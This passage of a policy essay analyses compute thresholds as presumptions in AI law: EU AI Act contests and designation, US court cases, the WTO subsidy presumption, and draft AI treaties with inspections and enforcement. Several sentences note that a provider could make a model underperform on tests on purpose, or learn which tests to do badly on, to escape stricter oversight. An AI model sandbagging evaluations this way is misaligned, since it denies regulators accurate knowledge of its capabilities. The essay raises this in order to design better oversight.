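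J can be low even when officials decide badly. If they tossed a coin for both models, r and d would each be 0.5 and J would be 0. The measure also ignores mistakes far from the line. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that a test based only on compute could miss small systems that critical infrastructure depends on, and cover large models that society hardly uses. To judge the design as a whole, a legislature also has to count the mistakes and compare how serious they are.

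### When contests are worth their cost

Suppose 40 models exceed the threshold and 25 of them don't belong in the upper tier. Under a conclusive trigger, all 25 stay there. If the law lets providers contest the classification, suppose they do so for 12 models. Officials rightly release eight that don't belong in the upper tier, wrongly release one that does, and reject the other three challenges.

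Let F be the cost of wrongly keeping one model in the upper tier, M the expected harm from wrongly releasing one, and A the cost of one proceeding to both sides together. The right to contest pays if

8F > M + 12A

If F is €5 million and A is €0.5 million, the eight correct releases save €40 million and the twelve proceedings cost €6 million. M must therefore be below €34 million.

That limit is 6.8 times F. If a missed model did nine times as much harm as a false alarm, M would be €45 million and the contests would result in a net loss of €11 million. So a high M, which can justify a presumption even when it is probably wrong, is also a reason not to allow rebuttal unless officials make very few mistakes.

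One more wrong release would halve the limit to €17 million. Making providers comply while they contest the presumption also lowers the limit, because much of the compliance cost comes early. Suppose a provider has spent half of F by the time of the decision, but three-quarters of the possible harm is still to come. The correct releases then save only €20 million, and M must be below about €19 million.

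Even when the contests are worth their cost, 17 ordinary models stay in the upper tier. The legislature could raise the threshold instead. Suppose a higher conclusive threshold excluded 15 of the 40 models, including 12 ordinary models and three that belonged in the upper tier. This would save 12F, or €60 million, without any proceedings, but cost 3M. The table compares both options, in millions of euros, with a conclusive trigger at the original threshold.

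| Harm from one wrong release (M) | Gain from a right to contest (34 − M) | Gain from a higher threshold (60 − 3M) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 | 45 |
| 20 | 14 | 0 |
| 50 | −16 | −90 |

Raising the threshold is best if M is below €13 million, allowing companies to contest is best if M is between €13 million and €34 million, and keeping the conclusive trigger is best above that. These figures are invented, but the pattern should hold more widely. Individual decisions are most useful when mistakes are serious enough to justify the effort of avoiding them, but not so serious that one wrong release outweighs all the correct ones.

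Designation becomes more valuable as M rises. Suppose officials investigate six models below the threshold, rightly designate two and wrongly designate one. If the duties work, this prevents 2M of harm and costs F + 6A, or €8 million, so the benefit exceeds the cost when M is above €4 million. A legislature that puts M at €50 million should therefore keep the power to designate models and abolish the right to contest. The EU's combination of designation and a right to contest makes sense for intermediate values of M.

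### The case for a fixed rule

Lawmakers face the same choice in many other fields. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, with standards, whose content an official or judge settles afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving dangerously is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards usually take more work to use, both for the people who have to guess what the law will require of them and for those who apply it. People are also more likely to comply if they can easily find out what the law requires.

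A company can check its planned compute against a threshold in an afternoon. Predicting whether officials would exempt its model from the classification requires lawyers, benchmark forecasts and a guess about its competitors' next models. The EU's presumption therefore works as a rule for providers that accept their classification, but providers that contest it face a standard that officials apply case by case.

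Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when lawmakers settle its content, so a rule can be complicated. The EU could adopt a rule that any model above 10^25 FLOP leaves the upper tier if it scores below a stated level on stated benchmarks. This would correct many wrong inclusions with little need for judgement. If it cut the cost of a proceeding from €0.5 million to €0.1 million, it would save €4.8 million a year with twelve contests annually. But benchmarks age quickly, and if officials had to revise the rule every six months at €2 million a time, the revisions would use up €4 million of that saving.

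Schauer (1991), a legal philosopher, defends rules in *Rules and the Rule of Law* by asking how well officials would do without them. A minimum driving age of sixteen, one of his examples, excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. Officials who could ignore the age limit would correct some of these mistakes and make others. Schauer asks whether it can be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand decisions to one that makes ten. If it isn't, pointing to an obvious injustice among the six doesn't show that officials should have more freedom.

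This argument is weaker when the rule is inaccurate. In the example with 40 models, the conclusive trigger produces 25 mistakes. The contests reduce that to 18, of which 17 are wrong inclusions and one is a wrong release. Officials would have to be remarkably bad to make more mistakes than a rule that is wrong most of the time. Schauer doesn't think the comparison always favours rules, but he counts the consequences of mistakes as well as their number, and a single wrong release may do more harm than eight wrong inclusions.

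Schauer is more interested in rules as a way of dividing power. The US Constitution requires senators to be at least thirty. Even if a minimum age of thirty-five would now serve the original purpose better, Congress can't apply it, because it can't revise the Constitution on its own. The AI Act divides power in a similar way. The Commission can change the compute threshold only by delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block, but it decides alone whether a provider has rebutted the presumption.

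Article 52(2) lets a provider show that its model is "exceptionally" free of systemic risk. If 25 of the 40 models above the threshold don't belong in the upper tier, exemptions are no longer exceptional. An official who keeps granting them is in effect raising the threshold, one provider at a time, without the Parliament or the Council having a say. If providers often succeed in rebutting the presumption, the Commission should therefore reconsider the threshold itself.

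The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a fixed rule in *Weinberger v. Salfi* (1975), although the rule clearly excluded some people it was not aimed at. Londo Salfi married in May 1972, apparently in good health. He had a heart attack within a month and died in November. The Social Security Administration refused benefits to his widow and her daughter solely because the marriage had lasted less than nine months. Congress had set this minimum to discourage people from marrying a dying person to collect benefits. Mrs Salfi could not have her claim approved by showing that she had married for other reasons.

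The Court upheld the rule by six votes to three. It asked whether Congress could rationally believe that the rule would reduce abuse, and that the expense and difficulty of deciding cases individually justified the rule's imprecision. The agency had received more than 1.8 million applications for the main types of benefit in 1973, though many applicants qualified on other grounds. Individual inquiries would have delayed payments to honest claimants, and nobody had shown that officials could reliably tell why a couple had married. The chance of winning at a hearing might also have encouraged more sham marriages.

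Congress had softened the nine-month rule without requiring hearings. A widow qualified after a shorter marriage if, for example, she and her husband had a child together. In 1967 Congress had also reduced the minimum from one year to nine months, after learning of marriages that fell slightly short. Legislators can soften a compute threshold in the same ways, by writing exceptions into the law or changing the number.

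The Court also relied on a case about businesses, *Mourning v. Family Publications Service* (1973). A regulation required sellers to disclose credit terms whenever customers could pay in more than four instalments, even if the seller charged nothing for credit. The Court had upheld it because covering all such sellers made evasion harder. That reasoning suits California's publication duties better than the EU's costlier upper-tier duties.

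### The case for a hearing

Two years before *Salfi*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Vlandis v. Kline* (1973) that Connecticut must let students contest a presumption that they were non-residents. Margaret Kline was studying in California when she became engaged to a lifelong Connecticut resident and applied to the state's university. The couple married in June 1971 and settled in Connecticut, where she registered her car and registered to vote. But a law that took effect in July treated her as a non-resident for as long as she was a student, because she had lived elsewhere when she applied. For the spring semester she had to pay $625, while residents paid $175.

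The Court held that Connecticut could not rely on a permanent presumption that was "not necessarily or universally true" when it had other reasonable ways to establish the facts. The state argued that deciding each case individually would be expensive and difficult. But after losing in a lower court, it had already adopted workable criteria, including where students voted, filed their tax returns and lived during the year.

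In *Salfi*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished *Vlandis* partly by the wording of the laws. Connecticut said that fees depended on residence and then refused to look at evidence of residence. The Social Security Act required nine months of marriage and did not mention sincerity. In *Elkins v. Moreno* (1978), the Court read *Vlandis* as limited to laws like Connecticut's and left open whether to overrule it.

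California's AI law should be safe under this distinction because it defines a frontier model by compute. A law could instead impose duties on models with "high-impact capabilities" and conclusively presume that every model above 10^25 FLOP has them. That law would be more vulnerable in an American court, even if it covered exactly the same models. The difference in wording seems a poor reason to treat the laws differently, since a legislature could avoid hearings just by leaving its real concern out of the text.

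The difference in evidence is a better guide for AI law. Connecticut could check where a student lived from documents, but no document shows why someone married. AI capabilities are harder to verify than residence but easier than motive. Officials can test a finished model and compare the results with those of competing models, although the provider may have made it perform badly on purpose. Before training, they have only the provider's forecast. The number of cases mattered a great deal in *Salfi*, but it is a weak argument here because the Commission would deal with dozens of models rather than a million claimants.

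This favours hearing the provider after training, even if the duties start earlier. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), summarised by FindLaw, the US Supreme Court similarly let the government stop disability payments before holding a hearing. It reasoned that doctors' reports and questionnaires already gave recipients enough protection, and that a hearing in every case would be slow and costly. The AI Act also imposes its burden first, but it expects the provider's full case at notification, when the evidence is weakest. A right to submit the finished model's test results would correct this, but it would give officials a second round of work.

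### Unequal resources and information

A right to contest is worth more to companies that can afford to use it. Suppose a successful contest would save a provider €2 million and 40% of contests succeed, so the expected saving is €800,000. A large developer with its own lawyers and testing staff can prepare its case for €300,000, so it goes ahead. A start-up that has to hire both would pay €1 million, so it doesn't. If their models are equally capable and the large developer wins, the models end up in different tiers because of their providers' budgets.

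The companies with the most reason to contest the presumption may be among those least able to afford it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel observes in an undated note, *EU AI Act*, that many models above the threshold are far smaller than the best-known ones, and that the cost of compliance makes their providers less competitive. The firm also expects litigation over several parts of the Act, including which models count as general-purpose and which company counts as the provider. A small company may have to settle those questions before it can contest the presumption.

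The AI Office could narrow the gap by running a standard set of tests at public expense. The tests that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed are fairly cheap, apart from the longer software tasks. But free testing would attract hopeless cases. If 30 providers contested instead of 12 and none of the extra contests succeeded, the proceedings would cost €15 million, and the limit on M would fall from €34 million to €25 million. However, a correct release saves ten times the cost of a proceeding, so the extra contests would save more than they cost if more than one in ten led to a correct release and none led to a wrong one.

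Officials have a different disadvantage: the provider holds most of the evidence. In *Salfi*, the Court noted that claimants would normally control any evidence about whether they knew of a terminal illness. Only couples who happened to have had a medical examination shortly before the wedding could have proved their case convincingly. If couples without an examination had received the benefit of the doubt, people planning a sham marriage could have avoided the doctor. An AI provider could likewise avoid testing its model's knowledge of biology and then report that it had found nothing alarming.

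The Commission could require the same evidence from every provider, including results on named tests, complete transcripts and a list of the tools the model used. It could treat any missing result as a sign that the model performs well. This would make selective reporting harder and help start-ups, which would know in advance what to submit. But if officials kept some test questions secret to prevent cheating, providers would find it harder to predict their results.

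### Political pressure and inconsistent decisions

Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject a provider's arguments if they are poorly substantiated and fail to demonstrate an exception. The Commission therefore has less discretion over contests than Quinn Emanuel's description of it as "broad" suggests. But the Act doesn't define how far behind the best models a model must be to qualify for an exception, so officials still have a lot of discretion in judging the evidence. They have even more over designation, where the Act lists seven criteria without weights and doesn't oblige them to act. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act has turned systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category.

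Wide discretion leaves room for political pressure. The Commission enforces the Act but is also responsible for Europe's competitiveness. A European start-up might warn that the upper-tier duties will drive it abroad, and a foreign government might threaten trade measures if the Commission designates one of its companies' models. Hacker and colleagues report earlier criticism that the Act's vague criteria could lead to uneven and politically influenced designations. Quinn Emanuel expects the AI Office to begin by cooperating with providers rather than applying the rules rigidly, partly because the EU is trying to become more competitive.

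An average can hide this kind of favouritism. Suppose officials release 50% of the borderline models from companies they want to protect and 10% of those from other companies. If the two groups are equally large, r is 0.3, the same as if impartial officials released 30% of each group. J would be no higher either, even though the law would be treating similar cases differently for a worse reason than a numerical threshold.

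Even impartial officials may give the compute figure different weight in different cases. Schauer would let an especially strong reason override a rule, but he wants the rule to start with a fixed weight that the decision-maker can't remove. Otherwise officials decide for themselves how much the rule limits them, and he thinks they will usually give themselves more power. The Commission's Guidelines come close to allowing this, because they let officials consider how far a model exceeds the threshold and how good a guide compute is to its capabilities. One team might treat 2 × 10^25 FLOP as strong evidence and another might almost ignore it.

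Published reasons would make both problems easier to detect. If the Commission released a model far behind the leaders from the upper tier but kept a similar one there, the second model's provider could cite the first decision. The Act requires only a list of the models in the upper tier, without reasons.

Detailed reasons can disclose trade secrets, show providers which tests to do badly on, or help someone choose a model for making a weapon. The Commission would have to publish shortened versions and spend time negotiating them with each provider. A brief statement of the reference model, the size of the gap and the main reason for the decision would avoid most of these difficulties and still let others compare cases.

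A fixed standard for release would produce more consistent decisions than publication alone. The Commission could, for example, release any model whose combined benchmark score is at least 0.5 below the reference model's. But this would create a second cliff, because a model 0.49 below would stay in the upper tier while one 0.51 below would leave. In the demonstration by Hobbhahn and colleagues, ordinary test errors typically moved scores by about 0.13, so chance would decide such cases. Still, a line based on benchmark scores is closer to what the Act is concerned with than one based on compute, and fewer models would be far on the wrong side of it.

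### Review in court

A provider whose challenge the Commission rejects has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The court can annul it if the Commission misread the law, got the facts wrong or broke a procedural rule. But it normally overturns complex technical judgements only for a manifest error. If experts could reasonably disagree about whether a model is among the most advanced, the Commission's view will probably stand.

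This limited review still requires judges to examine the evidence. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said that courts must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes all the relevant information, and supports the conclusions. A provider could therefore win by showing that officials had used a broken test or ignored a large difference in tools. It would be much less likely to win by arguing only that they had given biology too much weight and mathematics too little.

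The court can't reclassify a model itself. If it annuls a rejection, the Commission has to decide again and may reach the same result with better reasons. If the court takes 20 months and the new decision takes another six, a model with a commercial life of two years will be obsolete before its provider gets a final answer. Meta waited 33 months for a partial victory in its challenge to its gatekeeper status, and ByteDance's expedited case took eight months.

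Those delays give providers little reason to sue over a single model. A company that expects to release many similar models may still want a precedent, and large developers are more likely to be in that position. Their cases will then determine how "manifestly" in the Commission's Guidelines is interpreted for everyone else.

Litigation may also push officials who want to stay out of court towards releasing too many models, because a provider can sue over a rejection but hardly anyone can sue over a release. EU law generally lets people challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it affects them directly and sets them apart from everybody else. A member of the public who fears a dangerous model would almost certainly fail this test, and a competitor would struggle to meet it.

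The scientific panel could provide a counterweight, since it can issue an alert if it suspects that a released model belongs in the upper tier. For this to work, the Commission would have to tell the panel about every release and show it the evidence. Members with ties to the provider or its rivals would have to withdraw, and they may be a large share of the people who understand the tests.

The EU could also create a specialised board of appeal to hear challenges before they reach the court. The European Chemicals Agency has one, which includes technical experts as well as lawyers. The board could order new tests and assess a model's capabilities itself within a few months. But it would need the same scarce experts as the AI Office and the panel, and a provider could still go to court afterwards.

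### Deadlines and automatic expiry

A deadline would relieve providers that now have to comply for as long as the Commission takes to decide. The Digital Markets Act allows 45 working days for a first decision. If each of the twelve contests in the example occupied four officials for that long, the total would be 2,160 working days of staff time, or about what ten people work in a year. The workload could grow quickly. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

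The effect of a deadline depends on what happens when officials miss it. If the provider wins automatically, companies have a reason to flood the AI Office with documents, and a dangerous model may escape the duties because an official was ill. If the provider loses automatically, it can go to court, but it still has all the duties and officials have given no reasons for it to contest. A compromise would be to suspend only the duties that are expensive and easy to resume, such as repeated evaluations, and keep the duty to protect the model against theft, because nobody can get a model's parameters back once they are stolen.

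Schauer thinks a decision-maker can save time by following a rule after a quick look for strong reasons to depart from it, without a full inquiry in every case. Similarly, the AI Office could check within two weeks whether a provider has shown a large gap on the standard tests and reject the contest if it hasn't. This would give officials more time for the plausible cases. It would also hurt providers with unusual models, whose best arguments may not show up in a standard test.

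Automatic expiry would help providers whose models have fallen behind since notification. A classification could lapse after 18 months unless the Commission renewed it. The Act currently gives a provider no express right to reassessment if its model entered the upper tier by crossing the threshold. Expiry would also reduce the cost of early mistakes. If it lowered F from €5 million to €3 million, the eight correct releases in the example would save €24 million, and the contests would be worth their cost only if M were below €18 million. Expiry would therefore provide some of the benefit of a right to contest without requiring anyone to prove anything.

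A model may be just as harmful after 18 months, even if better ones exist by then. Officials would have to review every model before its upper-tier status expired, including the many that obviously belong there, and a busy office might let a dangerous model's status lapse. The Commission could reduce that risk by exempting models with known dangerous abilities from expiry, though providers would then contest the exemptions.

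The threshold could expire too. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) want the AI Office to reconsider relying on compute, because distillation and specialised small models may soon make compute a poor measure of risk. They wrote for a think tank project supported by Amazon and Microsoft, but others have raised similar concerns. According to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had called for a new threshold by April 2026, and the Commission had not committed to one.

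An expiry date would force the Commission to confirm or replace the threshold, say every two years. A change could help every provider in the same position at once, including those that can't afford to contest the presumption. But companies plan training runs many months ahead, which is harder when the threshold might soon change. Every review would also invite lobbying over where to set it. If the Commission missed the date, the presumption would disappear, and officials would have to prove the capabilities of every model they wanted to keep in the upper tier.

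## Presumptions in agreements between states

If a provider contests its classification under the EU AI Act, a regulator decides the case and a court can review the decision. States have no such authority above them unless they agree to create one. Suppose several governments agreed to limit the compute used to train AI, and one of them exceeded the limit with a training run it called harmless. The right to prove the run harmless would mean little if nobody could rule on the evidence. Governments once included a rebuttable presumption with a numerical threshold in a treaty on trade subsidies, where it stayed in force for five years.

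### The 5% presumption on subsidies

The World Trade Organization (WTO) began work in 1995 with an agreement that lets a member state complain if another member's subsidy causes "serious prejudice" to its interests. The original text, in the Trade Compliance Center's *Multilateral Agreements On Trade In Goods*, lists four effects that can amount to serious prejudice. A subsidy may push the complaining state's products out of the subsidising state's market, or out of a third country's. It may significantly undercut or hold down prices, or cause competitors to lose sales. It may also raise the subsidising state's share of the world market in a raw material or other primary product.

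Such effects are hard to prove, because the complaining state has to show what would have happened without the subsidy. Article 6.1 removed this burden if subsidies exceeded 5% of a product's value, in which case serious prejudice was "deemed to exist". Under Article 6.2, the subsidising state could rebut this presumption by showing that the subsidy had caused none of the four effects.

Suppose a government pays €24 towards every €400 bicycle its factories make. That is a subsidy of 6%, above the 5% threshold in Article 6.1, so a complaining state only had to prove that figure. A footnote to the agreement confirmed that it needed no other evidence of harm. The subsidising government then had to prove that the subsidy had caused none of four listed kinds of harm, and it would presumably have lost if the evidence was evenly balanced. If the subsidy had been €18 a bicycle, or 4.5%, the complaining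 state would have had to prove harm. The threshold didn't apply to farm products or civil aircraft, two heavily subsidised sectors.

No WTO official looked for subsidies above 5%. Another state had to complain, negotiate for up to 60 days and then ask for a panel of independent experts, which had about four months to report. The panel's report took effect unless all the members, including the winner, agreed to reject it, so the loser could not block it. If the loser ignored the ruling for six months, the winner could get permission to retaliate in proportion to the harm, typically with higher tariffs.

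The WTO could apply a presumption without a regulator because the accused state had no veto. That protection weakened in December 2019, when the WTO's appeal body lost its quorum after the United States blocked new appointments. A losing state could then stall a ruling by appealing to a body that couldn't hear the case.

### Indonesia's national car

In 1996 Indonesia exempted a car called the Timor, a version of the Korean Kia Sephia, from import duty and a 35% luxury sales tax. The European Communities and the United States complained to the WTO. According to the panel's report, the European Communities estimated the subsidy at 40–61% of the value of Timors assembled in Indonesia and 156–460% for those imported from Korea. Indonesia counted only the sales tax exemption and estimated the subsidy at 18.68% to 29.54%. The panel didn't have to choose between the estimates because all of them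 were far above the 5% threshold.

The agreement exempted developing countries from the presumption, however. Other members normally couldn't bring a serious-prejudice claim against a developing country, but they could if its subsidy met the conditions in Article 6.1. They then had to prove the harm with "positive evidence", so crossing the threshold allowed the case to go ahead but did not shift the burden of proof.

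According to the WTO summary, the panel found that the Timor's low price caused serious prejudice to European exports but not to American ones. The United States had shown a subsidy many times the threshold and still lost this claim. It might have won if the presumption had applied, since Indonesia would then have had to disprove all four effects.

### Why the presumption lapsed

The presumption had a five-year term and would end on 31 December 1999 unless the members decided to extend it. *Subsidies Used by North to Lapse End 1999?* (Raghavan, 1999) reports that at a committee meeting two months before that date, Canada, the European Community, South Korea, Turkey, the Czech Republic and Hong Kong wanted an extension. India, Brazil, Thailand, the Philippines and New Zealand opposed it. The United States said it could support an extension if there was a consensus, but there was none.

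The dispute was mainly about Article 8, a different rule with the same expiry date, which listed subsidies that no state could challenge. Critics said that it protected the practices of rich countries. Developing countries wanted to add to the list their own subsidies for exports and for the use of local parts, which the agreement banned, but the United States and other industrialised countries refused. India argued that the expiring provisions had benefited only developed countries.

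Raghavan reports no complaint about the 5% figure or the burden of proof. Developing countries gave up an advantage when the presumption lapsed, because they could use it against rich countries but were exempt from it themselves. The *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (1994), in a version updated after the lapse, marks Article 6.1 as expired but still contains the right of rebuttal in Article 6.2, although there is no longer a presumption to rebut. States can still complain of serious prejudice, but they have to prove it.

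An AI treaty with an expiry date could lose its threshold in the same way, through a dispute over an unrelated issue. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a fixed term followed by a vote on extension. This is simple and has good precedents, but developers who expect the limit to end could prepare for larger runs while it is still in force. A threshold that continues until the parties agree to change it would be safer, though governments may be less willing to accept a limit they can't easily leave.

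### Suspicion under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, one state's suspicion is enough to oblige another to explain itself, without any numerical threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the Convention as a model for part of its draft treaty and quotes the Convention's main provisions. A state that receives a request for clarification must answer within ten days. Any member can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site on another member's territory to settle questions about possible violations.

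The accused state cannot veto the inspection. The Convention's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours. Inspectors must respect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but the inspected state must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance.

This resembles a burden of production without a presumption. The accused state has to provide information, but it is not presumed to have broken the agreement, and a weak answer leads to further questions or an inspection rather than a verdict. An innocent government risks much less than it would under the WTO's 5% rule, where it could lose just for failing to prove a negative.

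In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state requested a challenge inspection, although governments accused each other of violations more than once. A request amounts to a formal accusation, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. A compute threshold could avoid this problem by starting an inquiry automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. This would be useful even if crossing the threshold proved nothing about the model.

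### A breach or an inquiry

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and treats any such run as a breach in itself. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted.

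Under the draft, if a state's AI development breaks the limits without authorisation, the other parties are also to assume that it aims at superintelligence. The draft doesn't provide for rebuttal of this presumption. The accused state can answer questions within five days and dispute the compute figure, but its good intentions are irrelevant. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, and use compute only as a proxy.

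The assumption has serious consequences because the draft allows any party to take "protective actions" against a state that is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes. The draft treats them as a last resort and requires them to be proportionate, but a government can take them without prior approval.

A harmless run above the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP can get an exemption only in advance. The treaty's technical body could allow such runs for purposes such as safety testing, self-driving cars or medicine. Training the protein model ESM3, for example, took slightly more than 10^24 FLOP, but hardly anyone would call it an attempt to build superintelligence. Without an exemption, the other parties would still have to treat a similar run as such an attempt.

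*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" in which crossing a compute threshold triggers an inquiry. Public bodies such as national AI safety institutes would test the model, with partial or full access to its inner workings. Developers might also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are below a set level. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to pause development.

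This proposal leaves some doubt about who bears the burden of proof. It calls for the institutes to be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But it requires a pause only if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they are neither convinced that the risk is acceptable nor able to determine that it is unacceptable. A treaty would have to specify the outcome in that case, because states would have no common court to settle it.

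### Who would decide

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an executive council governs the treaty. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and needs consensus to act, so either could block a challenge inspection on its own territory, and presumably also a finding that it had broken the treaty.

| | What starts the procedure | What the accused state must do | What happens if states disagree |
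|---|---|---|---|
| WTO subsidies agreement, 1995–1999 | A complaint about subsidies above 5% | Disprove all four effects | The panel's ruling stands unless every member rejects it |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Another state's suspicion | Explain itself and admit inspectors | The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP | Halt the run and answer questions | Either the United States or China can block an inspection |
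| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Development above a compute threshold | Have the model audited | The safety institutes judge the risk |

A right of rebuttal would work badly under a two-member council. The rival state could block even a good rebuttal if accepting it required consensus, and the accused state could save even a bad one if rejecting it required consensus. A conclusive trigger partly avoids this deadlock, because each government can compare the compute figure with the limit and act on its own conclusion. National safety institutes could solve the problem only if other governments trusted each institute to judge its own country's developers.

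Finke assumes that states cannot shut down each other's AI infrastructure and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations. This favours a clear limit, because a violator with a plausible defence can divide the governments that would otherwise condemn it. But a government that punished a state without hearing its defence might struggle to persuade others that the punishment was justified.

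### What a state would have to reveal

In a trade dispute, most of the evidence is prices and market shares, which a government can usually disclose without much harm. Evidence that a training run is harmless is more sensitive. Scher and colleagues would require a state to submit all its training code and data, along with a compute estimate, before any run above 10^22 FLOP, and to hand over intermediate versions of the model on request. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

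Inspectors could not remove data from the site, and the technical body would log who had seen it. But the draft also requires that body to share everything it receives with the United States and China. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would thus reveal its methods to the governments of its two strongest competitors. An honest state might refuse to provide such evidence, so its silence would be a weaker sign of guilt than a subsidising government's silence about prices.

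Some technical methods could reduce the amount a state has to disclose. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for AI agreements. These include cryptographic proofs of what a training run did and repeating declared computations to check that they match. Such methods can support a state's account of how it used its chips but can't show that the resulting model is harmless, so they help more with disputes over the basic fact than with a rebuttal. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could widen the range of AI risks on which the two countries cooperate.

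### Time for a violator

The strongest objection to an inquiry is that training can finish first. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in just under three days. The draft allows five days for clarification, and the Convention allows ten. During the 60 days of talks that the WTO allowed before a state could request a panel, the same chips could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold.

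A treaty can keep a violator from gaining time by requiring it to stop training while it argues its case. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that discovers a run above the limits must halt it and may resume only with permission. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, leaving 10,000 of them idle for ten days costs $4.8 million, or less if they can do other work, which is a modest price for a hearing. But a state determined to build a dangerous model may keep training anyway.

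A presumption or a conclusive limit works only if someone detects the run. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than ten megawatts, roughly the power for 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Better training methods make detection harder. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, about 1,100 chips could match the three-day run within two years. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training as well as large runs.

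The case for allowing rebuttal is stronger between states in one respect, because a mistake can do more harm. If the EU wrongly classifies a model, the provider pays for some unnecessary testing and security, whereas a government that wrongly concludes a rival is building superintelligence may sabotage or bomb a data centre, and the rival may retaliate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) starts from the risk of catastrophic harm from AI and proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training runs beyond a critical threshold. That risk supports a strict limit on training, but a mistaken attack could also be catastrophic.

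The treaty could keep a strict limit on training and allow rebuttal only before an attack. Crossing the limit would be a breach, and the state would have to stop at once whatever its purpose. The breach would create a rebuttable presumption about the state's motive, so before anyone used force, the state could show that it was training a weather model. A state that kept training during the hearing would lose the right to rebut. This would give a harmless run some protection without giving a violator more time to train, though a government that feared it had only three days to act might not wait for the hearing.
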